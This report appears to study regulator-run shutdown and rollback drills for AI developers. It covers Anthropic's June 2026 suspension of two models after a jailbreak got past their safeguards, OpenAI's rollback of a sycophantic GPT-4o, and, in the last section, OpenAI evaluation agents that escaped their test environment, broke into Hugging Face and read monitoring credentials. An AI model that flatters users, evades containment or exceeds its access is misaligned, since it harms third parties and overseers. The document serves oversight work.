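# Regulator-run exercises to test whether AI developers can shut down and roll back their models

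## What shutdown, rollback and adverse scenario exercises are

Developers of the most capable AI models say they can stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, or go back to an earlier version of it. One way for a regulator to check this claim is to run an exercise. The regulator writes an adverse scenario (a hypothetical bad event, such as a model that has begun breaking into other companies' computers), orders the developer to respond, and measures the result.

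Shutdown here means stopping a model from running, for some or all users and tasks, including work already in progress. Rollback means replacing a model or its settings with an earlier version and restoring service on that version. A company can be good at one and bad at the other because of how these models run.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing by itself. To run the model, a company copies the weights onto inference servers, which are machines full of graphics processors (GPUs) that compute each reply. A big service runs many such copies at once. Users reach these servers only through a gateway, which counts their requests and passes them on. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an academic cluster whose gateway runs no models. Some of the cluster's models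 stay loaded around the clock, the largest on a full node of eight GPUs, while others load when first requested and unload when idle.

People use commercial models through the developer's own apps, through other firms' software that sends requests to a programming interface (an API), and through cloud companies that resell access. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) lists three channels for Anthropic's model Claude: Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

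A model reached through any of these routes may be acting as an agent, which means it works through a long task on its own, sometimes for hours, repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step. The developer's own staff also use models, including unreleased ones, for coding and research on systems that the public cannot access.

### Stopping it at each point

The easiest way for the developer to start a shutdown is to set the gateway to refuse requests for the model. The apps and the API should stop responding soon afterwards, but the servers behind the gateway may still be finishing replies they had begun, and the weights are still in memory.

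Shutting down the servers also ends that work, but large clusters repair themselves. In the training cluster described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), software replaces failed serving units on healthy machines without waiting for a person. This is useful in normal operation, but during a shutdown, engineers who only kill servers may see new ones start, so they also have to change the scheduling software's instructions. Similarly, unloading an on-demand model in the academic cluster achieves little while the gateway is open, because the next request loads it again.

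When a cloud reseller hosts a model, the developer may have no server it can shut down. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon runs each provider's models in dedicated accounts inside its own cloud, and that the providers cannot access those accounts. Amazon presents this as a privacy protection, but it also implies that Anthropic cannot unload Claude without Amazon's help, unless the two companies have arranged some other control. Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call whoever has technical control of a given switch the "intervention owner" and warn that this may not be the developer. An exercise that leaves out resellers would therefore test only part of the service.

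Cutting off an agent's model stops the agent from taking further steps, but programs it has already started on other machines can keep running, and its passwords and access keys remain valid. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that addresses both problems. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs.

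Closing every public channel does not affect use inside the company, so internal use needs a separate way to stop it. Scribner reported that under OpenAI's rule, when the monitoring system flags an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A team that cannot decide in that time must therefore pause the agent.

Another way to shut down a model is to cut power to the machines running it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quoted Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cut-off is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." That holds for a company that controls the building and knows which machines to unplug, but cutting power from outside works less well. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) judged that cutting power from the grid is a weak backstop at best, partly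 because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when their grid connection failed. It also cuts power to everything else in the building.

So "the model is off" can mean half a dozen things. A useful measure is stop time, the time from an authenticated order until a stated share of the model's activity has ended. That share has to cover every point above, or a company could report a short stop time for its chat app while resellers' copies were still running.

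### Why rollback is a separate ability

A shutdown requires control over machines and accounts. For a rollback, the company must also have kept the old weights and the settings and software that go with them. It must then find GPUs to run the old model, load and check the weights, move the traffic over, and confirm that the model's answers are acceptable.

The *Beam* report describes how a single serving instance (one running copy of the model) changes versions. It pauses generation, receives the new weights and verifies them before adopting them. An instance that keeps failing verification drops out of service. If a company rolls back this way, a few instances at a time, some will still be running the dangerous version after others have switched to the safe one, so the problem that prompted the rollback can continue well into the process.

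Three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 give some idea of how long fixes and rollbacks take. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, Anthropic corrected a request-routing fault on September 4, but did not finish the fix on Vertex AI until September 16 and on Bedrock until September 18. It fixed a compiler fault by rollback, for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12. These bugs affected the quality of answers, so two weeks is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic could act under an emergency order. The differences between platforms are more informative. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), any change to the infrastructure has to be validated on all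 of them, a check that isn't needed to switch a model off.

An earlier version may also share the fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) allows for this in its definition of full market removal, which can include pulling previous versions when nobody yet knows whether reverting would solve the problem. Some scenarios therefore call for a shutdown with no rollback, at least for a while. Restore time needs to be measured separately, from the order until an earlier version is serving at a stated level of quality.

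Neither shutdown nor rollback can recall what a model has already produced. If a user has received a design for a pathogen and shared it, stopping the model prevents further such answers but doesn't remove the design from circulation.

### Measures between doing nothing and full shutdown

Most incidents will not justify turning a model off for everybody. This report uses the graded scheme from the same paper by O'Brien and colleagues, who were at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They sorted the options into five groups, building partly on an earlier list of deployment controls.

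| Measure | Examples | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block certain customers, or serve only an approved list | The full model, for everyone still allowed |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour or the number of applications | The full model, at lower volume |
| Restrictions on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, limit its autonomy | A weaker model, for everyone |
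| Restrictions on use | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | The model, for the remaining uses |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, power it off, destroy it, or bar redeployment until an independent review approves | Nothing, or only the developer's internal copies |

Companies have used several of these. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites as a minor case of emergency response. OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that these two cases are not very reassuring, because neither model had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it. A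 model built into thousands of products is much harder to withdraw. Mainly for this reason, they want gentler options, and want developers and customers whose work is critical to safety to agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

Measures short of a full shutdown can fail. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model secretly diverts other users' requests to get itself more computing power. An automatic limit closes the API to all but a short list of essential customers, who still get wrong answers to about 15 percent of their requests. The security team studies the pattern, concludes that somebody has hacked the service and, with the chief executive asleep, orders a full shutdown on its own authority. It later finds that the model was responsible, and the company decides not to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that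 model would do the same. This would make a decent adverse scenario for a real exercise because it tests whether staff notice that a partial measure has failed, who may order a shutdown at five in the morning, and whether anyone tries to roll back too quickly.

The scheme depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with openly published weights, because anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot enforce restrictions on it.

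### Declared and exercised capability

A capability is declared if a firm says in a policy, report or attestation that it has it, and exercised if the firm has demonstrated it on real systems while someone else measured the result.

Much of what outsiders know about shutdown is what developers have declared, and some of that is only a promise to develop procedures. A version of Anthropic's safety policy that predates its February 2026 revision promised procedures for restricting access in emergencies and said, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits the company for covering incidents but objects that it promised to develop procedures instead of describing existing ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that incident response across the field is fragmented and sometimes improvised, and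 calls for both exercises and tools that can return a system to a known-safe checkpoint.

Real withdrawals are better evidence. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, distinguishes withdrawals that a company carried out from procedures that it had only planned. The withdrawal of two models in June 2026, announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), belongs in the first category. It counts as exercised capability only to the extent that someone outside the company measured how quickly and completely the models stopped.

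Regulators can use two main kinds of exercise. In a tabletop exercise, participants hear a scenario and say what they would do, without touching any system. In a live drill, staff carry out the response on real or production-like systems. Emergency planners have long made this distinction. *Continuum of Exercises*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, separates discussion-based from operations-based exercises and notes that exercises take longer to plan the more capability they test. *Maintaining Effective Information Technology (IT) Security Through Test, Training, and Exercise Programs* (Radack, 2006) summarises guidance from the US standards agency NIST that also describes tests with numerical results, such as checking whether a call tree, in which each person phones the next, finishes within a set time.

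Suppose a developer has written that it can stop its model at a cloud reseller within an hour, at any time of day. The written claim alone does not show that it can. In a tabletop exercise, the regulator asks the staff whom they would phone, and may learn that two teams each thought the other had the reseller's number. Finding this out is valuable and takes little effort, but even if everyone answers correctly, the regulator still does not know whether the number works. So one night it has the staff make the calls and times them. If the right engineer picks up after, say, 12 minutes, the regulator still does not know whether that engineer has permission to disable the model, or whether the command works.

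Only a live drill can show how long a shutdown takes. The engineer gives the command on the real service or a close copy, while an observer keeps sending requests and records when the last answer arrives. The result covers only one occasion and one scenario. It cannot rule out an undisclosed copy of the model, and a drill with a well-behaved model is weak evidence about one that resists. If the drill uses a close copy, the real service may also respond differently. But the drill gives the regulator a measurement that does not rely on the developer's own account. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar exercises for AI, which would record how long staff take to assess an incident, how long an intruder stays in the system and how well the company discloses what happened.

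### What a bank stress test is

The best-known regulatory test against an adverse scenario is the bank stress test, which is a calculation rather than a drill. The regulator writes a hypothetical recession or market shock, with figures for variables such as unemployment and house prices, and equations turn those figures into losses on the bank's loans and investments. The result is an estimate of the capital (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses) that the bank would have left. In the main American test, the Federal Reserve does this with its own models. Nobody at the bank has to sell an asset, phone a customer or switch anything off, so a bank can pass comfortably even if its staff would handle a real crisis badly. An AI regulator can still learn from banking's long experience with deciding how much of a test to keep secret and with firms that adjust themselves to whatever the test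 measures. For the part in which people have to act under time pressure, it needs examples other than bank stress tests.

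## Withdrawing released models: Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and GPT-4o in 2025

In June 2026 Anthropic shut down two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every user within hours of a US government order. Fourteen months earlier OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot, because the new version flattered people. Both were real events rather than drills, and no regulator timed them. However, records left by outsiders allow a rough estimate of how long the shutdown took, and OpenAI published its own timing of the rollback.

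### The hours of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work on computer security. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells Claude, had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

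Accounts of Friday differ. A senior White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the order came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic told the same reporters that officials first asked for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. After the story appeared, one of the people close to Anthropic denied that anyone had begged or even asked, and said the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the call with Amodei took place at 1pm Eastern time, but an official said the government had already spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company.

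Some of the disagreement may come from who was on which call, since officials could have spoken to other Anthropic staff before they reached Amodei. But the accounts can't both be right about whether Anthropic got a request or an ultimatum. The 90-minute figure also comes from people on Anthropic's side. If the figure is correct, the deadline passed at 2:30pm with Fable 5 still running.

The evening is easier to reconstruct because some of the records were made automatically. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 "hi" about once a minute and logged the result. Two services that copy companies' status notices kept the other records. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has Amazon's.

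| Eastern time, June 12 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei | Person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
| 1:00pm | Government demands that both models come down within 90 minutes | Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | IsDown |
| 9:01pm | Fable 5 still works in Anthropic's chat app and coding tool | Willison |
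| 9:26pm | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | Pingoru |
| 9:57pm | Last reply in the API log | Willison |
| 9:59pm | First refusal in the API log | Willison |

The first logged refusal came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter and almost nine hours after the 1pm phone call. The letter is the better starting point because stop time runs from an authenticated order. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The gap between the two figures makes it harder to write a stop time into a rule, because a developer will want the clock to start with the formal document, while an official who phoned hours earlier will want it to start sooner.

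It is unknown how much of the 4 hours and 38 minutes Anthropic spent on engineering. It spent some of that time working out what the letter meant. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night, after reading the letter and realising that it in effect required the models to go offline. Willison's account went from a normal reply just before 9:58pm to an error message a minute later, so Anthropic could probably have cut off its own API much faster if it had decided to at 5:21pm.

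However, the log covers only one account on one channel. It cannot show when Amazon finished revoking access, when running agents stopped, or whether Anthropic unloaded the models from its servers. It also doesn't cover Anthropic's own staff, although the order applied to its foreign employees too. Amazon's notice, which appeared more than four hours after the letter, suggests that Anthropic needed Amazon's help to stop the models on Amazon's service.

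The table also shows that Anthropic's status page announced the suspension 69 minutes before Willison lost access. The warning was a courtesy to ordinary customers, but in a real emergency it would have given a criminal using the jailbreak over an hour to finish.

### How a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all

Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order's wording did not require Anthropic to turn anything off. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the license requirement applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Canada. Non-compliance could bring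 civil and criminal penalties.

In O'Brien and colleagues' graded scheme, the order was a restriction on users. Anthropic could not apply it because it took effect at once and the company had, in its own words, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover.

The government may have intended the letter to take the models offline. When Amodei rang about its effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. If so, officials may have used the export rule simply because it was available. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it novel for the Commerce Department to treat an AI model as an item under these rules and access to it as an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal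 ground". At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic can restrict access by organisation because it knows which organisation holds an account, but it doesn't know the citizenship of the person using the account. Weeks earlier, at the government's request, it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, according to a source close to Anthropic who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. When the government partly relented on June 26, it dropped the license requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a letter described in Reddie (2026), *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

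A developer's claim that it can restrict a model to certain users means little unless it specifies which users. A regulator could check much of this without a live test, by asking what the developer records about each account and how quickly it can filter accounts using those records. If the Commerce Department had asked in May, it would have known in advance that an order against foreign nationals would cut off all users.

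### The argument over whether to stop

Officials could point to Anthropic's own warning that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release because of their skill at hacking. Safeguards had made Fable 5 acceptable to release, and Amazon had just got past them. A White House official told Politico that officials ran the findings by the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". At least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was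 unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later reran the work, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. It added that before launch the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so treating one as grounds for a recall would stop all new releases. The letter had not specified the danger, and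 Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models but said it should do so through a process set out in statute.

The public evidence on the technical question tends to support Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. This evidence is not fully independent, because Anthropic gave her the report and made the comparisons between models itself. The NSA's reasoning is not public. The US official told Axios that during the talks that followed, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Anthropic's first fixes not good enough. Anthropic wrote afterwards that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which may not contradict the official's account.

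The two sides disagreed about the jailbreak and spent an afternoon arguing while the model stayed up. The officials' best point is that when a government has good reason to fear an attack, a developer that insists on settling the evidence first could make a fast technical shutdown worthless. Anthropic's best point is that a phone call with no stated threat is a poor basis for cutting off a product that, by its count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. An exercise that starts with an order everyone accepts would skip this dispute, which may have taken longer on June 12 than the engineering.

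### What customers lost

Customers got almost no notice. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned site where programmers keep and share code, suspended Fable 5 that day in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot, and apologised. By contrast, for the ordinary retirement of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, GitHub (2026) posted a notice on March 31 that named May 6 as the last day, suggested a replacement and asked customers to update their workflows in the meantime.

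The other Claude models kept working, which limited the disruption. The error message that Willison's script received named an older model, Opus 4.8, as the substitute, but the request was not forwarded to it, so software that called Fable 5 by name failed until someone changed it. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how its reviewer's development workflow "was stopped in its tracks". According to Nolan, the British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from firms including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They complained in their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

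A sudden shutdown also moves traffic to the models still running. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 12 minutes of raised error rates on the substitute model that same night. Anthropic's notice gave no cause, and such short faults are common enough that the timing may be a coincidence. A regulator running a drill would still want to monitor the substitute model for errors.

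Withdrawing an established model would cause more disruption than this. Fable 5 had been public for three days. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and it was off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. Few firms can have built much on it by Friday night. O'Brien and colleagues made the same objection to treating the quick withdrawals of Tay and Galactica as reassuring.

### How the models came back

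Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, and the models returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on July 1. Anthropic promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible, and they followed soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Copilot had Fable 5 again by the evening of July 1, according to a GitHub post copied by TraeAI (2026).

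Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. This was not a rollback, because Fable 5 had no earlier version to return to. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. It also caused more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions.

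Restore time is therefore hard to state for this case. If Opus 4.8 counts as an acceptable earlier version, restore time was close to zero, because Opus 4.8 was already running when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Customers who needed Fable 5's abilities waited 19 days, and some would say they did not get the same model back. Most of those days were spent negotiating and building and testing the classifier, which no drill would speed up. But the case shows why the "stated level of quality" in the definition has to be set before timing begins.

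### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

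Harmful advice could thus reach people for up to five days. The rollback accounts for only the last day, and OpenAI took longer to notice the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's posts.

The first warning came before the release, when some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers relied on the test and trial results and released the model, which they later called the wrong decision.

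Those numbers may have shared a flaw with the training. OpenAI tunes its models by having them write answers, scoring these with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A trial that asks users whether they like the result is a poor way to detect sycophancy for the same reason. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

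This rollback should have been easy, because OpenAI controlled the whole product, knew which version it wanted, and had been running that version for everyone until a few days before. It still took a day, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. OpenAI might have moved faster, and accepted outages, if people's lives had depended on it. Nobody has published evidence either way, but a drill could provide it. Changing the system prompt could also serve as an interim measure. OpenAI's change reached users hours before the older model did and needed no new machines, but this approach would be much less useful against a model that ignores its instructions.

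### When users want the old model back

In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn only an update to GPT-4o. That August it removed the model itself from ChatGPT's menu, for commercial reasons, after launching a successor, GPT-5, on August 7. Users protested at once, many because they missed the older model's warmth. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and it was soon back in their menu.

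OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o but unwilling to keep it withdrawn once customers were angry. OpenAI did not base the removal on a safety finding, and a company under a government order would have had less room to give way. But companies will make most decisions to pull a model themselves, on incomplete evidence and with revenue at stake. Users' attachment had been building for some time. In May 2025, OpenAI had already written that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier.

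Anthropic's customers had three days to get used to Fable 5 before it was withdrawn, while GPT-4o's customers had well over a year. An exercise that tests only whether the shutdown mechanism works will not detect this difference. Regulators might detect it if they also ask who decides to withdraw a model and who can overrule that decision when customers complain.

### What a rollback does not undo

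A rollback changes which model answers future requests but doesn't undo work that the withdrawn version has already finished. GitHub advertised Fable 5 for long, autonomous coding tasks and offered it in an agent that runs in the cloud. Any code the agent had added to a customer's product by Friday evening stayed there after the model was withdrawn. If a model were withdrawn because it tended to write insecure code, someone would have to find every change it had made, which is possible only where records show which version made each change. The harm may also be on a third party's computers, as it was in OpenAI's accidental cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

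Withdrawing a model can do more harm when it interrupts a task. For example, an agent might be moving a company's customer records from one database to another when its model is withdrawn. The records would be split between the two, and the older model that takes over may not understand the plan. A developer that can stop a model in seconds might do better to let certain tasks reach a safe point first, unless the danger comes from those tasks.

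Memories stored before a rollback also carry over. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations, so the restored model would still have access to notes saved during those days in April. If the faulty version had recorded, say, that a user was right to distrust his doctor, the restored model would start its next conversation with him with that note in memory. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its posts describe no clean-up of memories, and how often anything like this happened is unknown.

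Withdrawing a model does not remove the answers it has already given. People paste them into emails, reports and programs, and they act on the model's advice. If someone quit a job that Saturday because GPT-4o encouraged it, the rollback on Tuesday did not get the job back. Amazon's researchers had the attack code that Fable 5 wrote for them before the government heard of it.

Customers adapt their own systems to a new model. They rewrite their prompts, adjust the software that reads its answers, and drop checks that the old version needed. If the model is withdrawn, these changes remain, even though they were made for a model that is no longer available. Data policies can also differ between versions. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, while no data was kept for the other Claude models in Copilot. Anthropic could therefore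 still hold three days of data from a firm that had returned to Opus 4.8. GitHub gave customers five weeks to prepare for the end of Sonnet 4. In an emergency rollback, they would have to do the same work after the model was withdrawn, and the developer could report that the old version was running normally while its customers' products were still broken.

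## Stopping models inside a developer: OpenAI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking skill left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had to work out for itself which models to stop, whereas everyone involved already knew which model to withdraw or roll back in the cases of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI began stopping the tests six days after the intrusion ended, and learned only the next day that its own models had carried it out.

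Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. There is little outside confirmation of how OpenAI responded. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior independently, but METR (2026) listed OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes as out of scope. OpenAI did have outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

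### The response, date by date

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken over a shared software server, and take it offline |
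| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 9, 08:30 | Agents run code in an application that a customer hosts on Modal, a cloud company |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has already reported to law enforcement |
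| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face's intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks new runs of the evaluation |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
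| July 23 | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday, July 16, the company wrote that its AI-assisted monitoring had caught the attack "earlier this week". By then it had closed the hole and rebuilt the affected machines, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. The time of the last recovered action is from Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies' teams connected.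 So when OpenAI stopped its evaluation on July 19, it protected its own network, which the agents were by then attacking, but did not help Hugging Face.

The two companies found the connection almost by accident. OpenAI's responders came across Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

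Stopping the models took much longer than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI had blocked the evaluation by July 20, but it was still shutting down versions of the models on July 29. The last was a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that received little traffic. Responders had missed it when they reported the whole family shut down on July 23. A company can't tell when it has stopped a model without a full list of where the model is running.

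### Four intervals an exercise could measure

These dates give rough values for four intervals that a regulator could time in an exercise. The table lists them for OpenAI, starting from the first confirmed extraction of Hugging Face's data.

| Interval | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | First data taken from Hugging Face, to the alert of July 19 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Detection to understanding | The alert, to OpenAI's link with Hugging Face on July 20 | 12 to 36 hours |
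| Understanding to stop | Responders trace the alert to the evaluation, to the end of its last run | Unknown |
| Stop to notice | Responders begin stopping the evaluation, to OpenAI telling Hugging Face | 6 to 30 hours |
| | The same start, to OpenAI telling the public | 30 to 54 hours |
| | The same start, to OpenAI telling the authorities | Unknown |

The ranges are wide because OpenAI gave only a date for some events. They also depend on the assumption that those dates are in UTC, like the times in OpenAI's list of key events.

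The interval from event to detection was by far the longest that can be computed, and it grows to eleven and a half days if the clock starts when the agents got back onto the internet on July 8. But OpenAI could also argue that it was very short, since one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, around the time it first happened. On that reading, OpenAI detected the problem almost at once and then took nearly eight weeks to understand it. A regulator would have to decide beforehand whose noticing counts as detection. I am inclined to count only people who can stop the model, or who have a duty to tell someone who can.

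"Understanding" also needs a definition. The responders must have known by 17:37 on July 19 that an evaluation was causing the trouble, because they began stopping it then, so working out the cause took them at most 5 hours and 34 minutes. They found out whom the agents had harmed only the next day, and they needed Hugging Face's help to do so. They deserve credit for starting to stop the evaluation before they knew about the damage outside OpenAI.

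However, these agents could do a lot in 5 hours and 34 minutes. Less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The time from understanding to stop cannot be calculated, because OpenAI has not published when responders traced the alert to the evaluation or when the last run ended. For the main model, five days passed between the link with Hugging Face and the end of all training and use.

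OpenAI gave notice fairly quickly once it knew what had happened, but Hugging Face might care more about the nine days or so between the first theft of its data and OpenAI's message. OpenAI's report has no entry for telling any government body. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. California's AI safety law probably set no deadline for OpenAI, since it did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

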